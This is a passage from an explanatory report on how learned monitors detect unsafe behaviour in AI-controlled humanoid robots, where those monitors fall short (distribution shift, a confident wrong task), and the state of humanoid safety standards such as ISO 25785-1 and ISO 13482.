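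Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety rating. This claim is too strong, because their 99.4% accuracy comes from simulated states, and a safety rating also depends on the hardware, the detection of faults and the development process. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later wrote that a learned monitor of this kind doesn't provide a certifiable guarantee.

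The monitor is also vulnerable to distribution shift, like any other trained network. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, it detected 74.7% of unsafe states, compared with 88.8% under the default settings. Most of the unsafe labels came from the upper body hitting something during a stop while the legs stood still. The results therefore apply more to collisions with equipment in a known work cell than to falls, and they don't cover a person stepping into the robot's path.

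### Why a confident mistake raises no alarm

Unpredicted behaviour is hardest for these detectors to catch when the robot competently does the wrong task. One example is the robot that identifies its task from the kitchen and reaches for a cup when somebody asks for a plate. Small changes to the network probably won't alter that movement, because the demonstrations strongly support it. Successive plans will also agree with each other, and the camera images will look familiar, so all three signals can stay below their thresholds even though the robot is reaching for the wrong object.

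Lee and Har's simulated tests don't measure this because, unlike LIBERO-CF, they include no requests for a different task in a familiar scene. Their detector can catch some memorised behaviour. In one run, the arm put a bowl where the plate used to be, and the alarm went off before the failure. But the plate's new position made that scene different from the training scenes, whereas in the kitchen example only the request is different.

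To catch a competent mistake, a monitor has to compare what the robot is doing with the original request. A vision-language model can do this if it receives that request, but it can't detect goal drift if it receives only the planner's current subgoal. The table lists the most suitable measures for this and the other main sources of surprise.

| Source of surprise | What is most likely to catch it | What can miss it |
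|---|---|---|
| Small errors that grow during a movement | Consistency checks, disagreement between altered networks | A slow video monitor |
| Shortcut to a familiar but wrong task | Tests with two possible tasks in one scene, a video monitor with the original request | Detectors of unfamiliar scenes |
| Movement that a reward never penalised, such as a swinging arm | Tests with a dummy nearby, a light curtain | Monitors whose threshold comes from runs with the same movement |
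| Planner that drifts from its goal | Comparing the room with the original request | Checks on individual steps |
| Behaviour changed by an update | Repeating the old tests on the new version | Test results from the old version |
| Lost connection | Automatic stop after a time limit | Tests with a working connection |

Unusually, the light curtain doesn't depend on understanding the robot. It triggers the same stop whether the robot has learned a bad movement, has a fault or is about to do what its designers intended. But it works only where people normally stay outside a boundary, which rules out most of the jobs people want a household humanoid to do.

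### Standards for robots that can fall

Prather and Keller's report comes from a humanoid study group at the IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards. The group found that specialised robot safety standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without power. One American standard for industrial mobile robots doesn't exclude legs, but it covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

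The group also questions whether failures per hour are the right measure for balance. A humanoid can fall even when every component is working, depending on its movement and the floor. The report therefore recommends analysing functional insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 does for cars, alongside faults.

The study proposes two stages of work. The IEEE and ASTM, another standards organisation, would first develop stability metrics and repeatable tests, such as walking on uneven ground, carrying loads and recovering from pushes. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, would then use the results to set minimum safety requirements, including how a robot should behave when it falls. A joint working group of ISO, the IEEE and ASTM would coordinate this, and a shared classification would establish which rules apply to which robots. For robots near people, the study group also wants rules on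 safe-fall zones and on movements that signal what the robot is about to do. The Robot Report notes that the study identifies gaps and isn't a standard.

The main standard in preparation is ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels they have. It was a working draft in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), and ISO has since listed it as a committee draft under review. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and publication is planned for around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told a conference that the new hazards the standard has to address include falls after a loss of power.

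China is also working on rules for humanoids. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* describes a national system of standards with a part on safety and ethics, but gives no technical requirements. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports plans for mandatory rules on privacy and emotional dependence, but does not mention falls or emergency stops.

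ISO 25785-1 will apply to industrial settings, so it won't cover a humanoid that makes beds in a home. The closest standard for home use is ISO 13482, on service robots. The 2014 edition calls for designers to minimise the risk of overturning and falling, but for stability it refers to wheelchair standards. A new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final draft and will cover both personal and commercial robots. Its published summary mentions physical contact with people and functional safety, but not robots that fall when they lose power.
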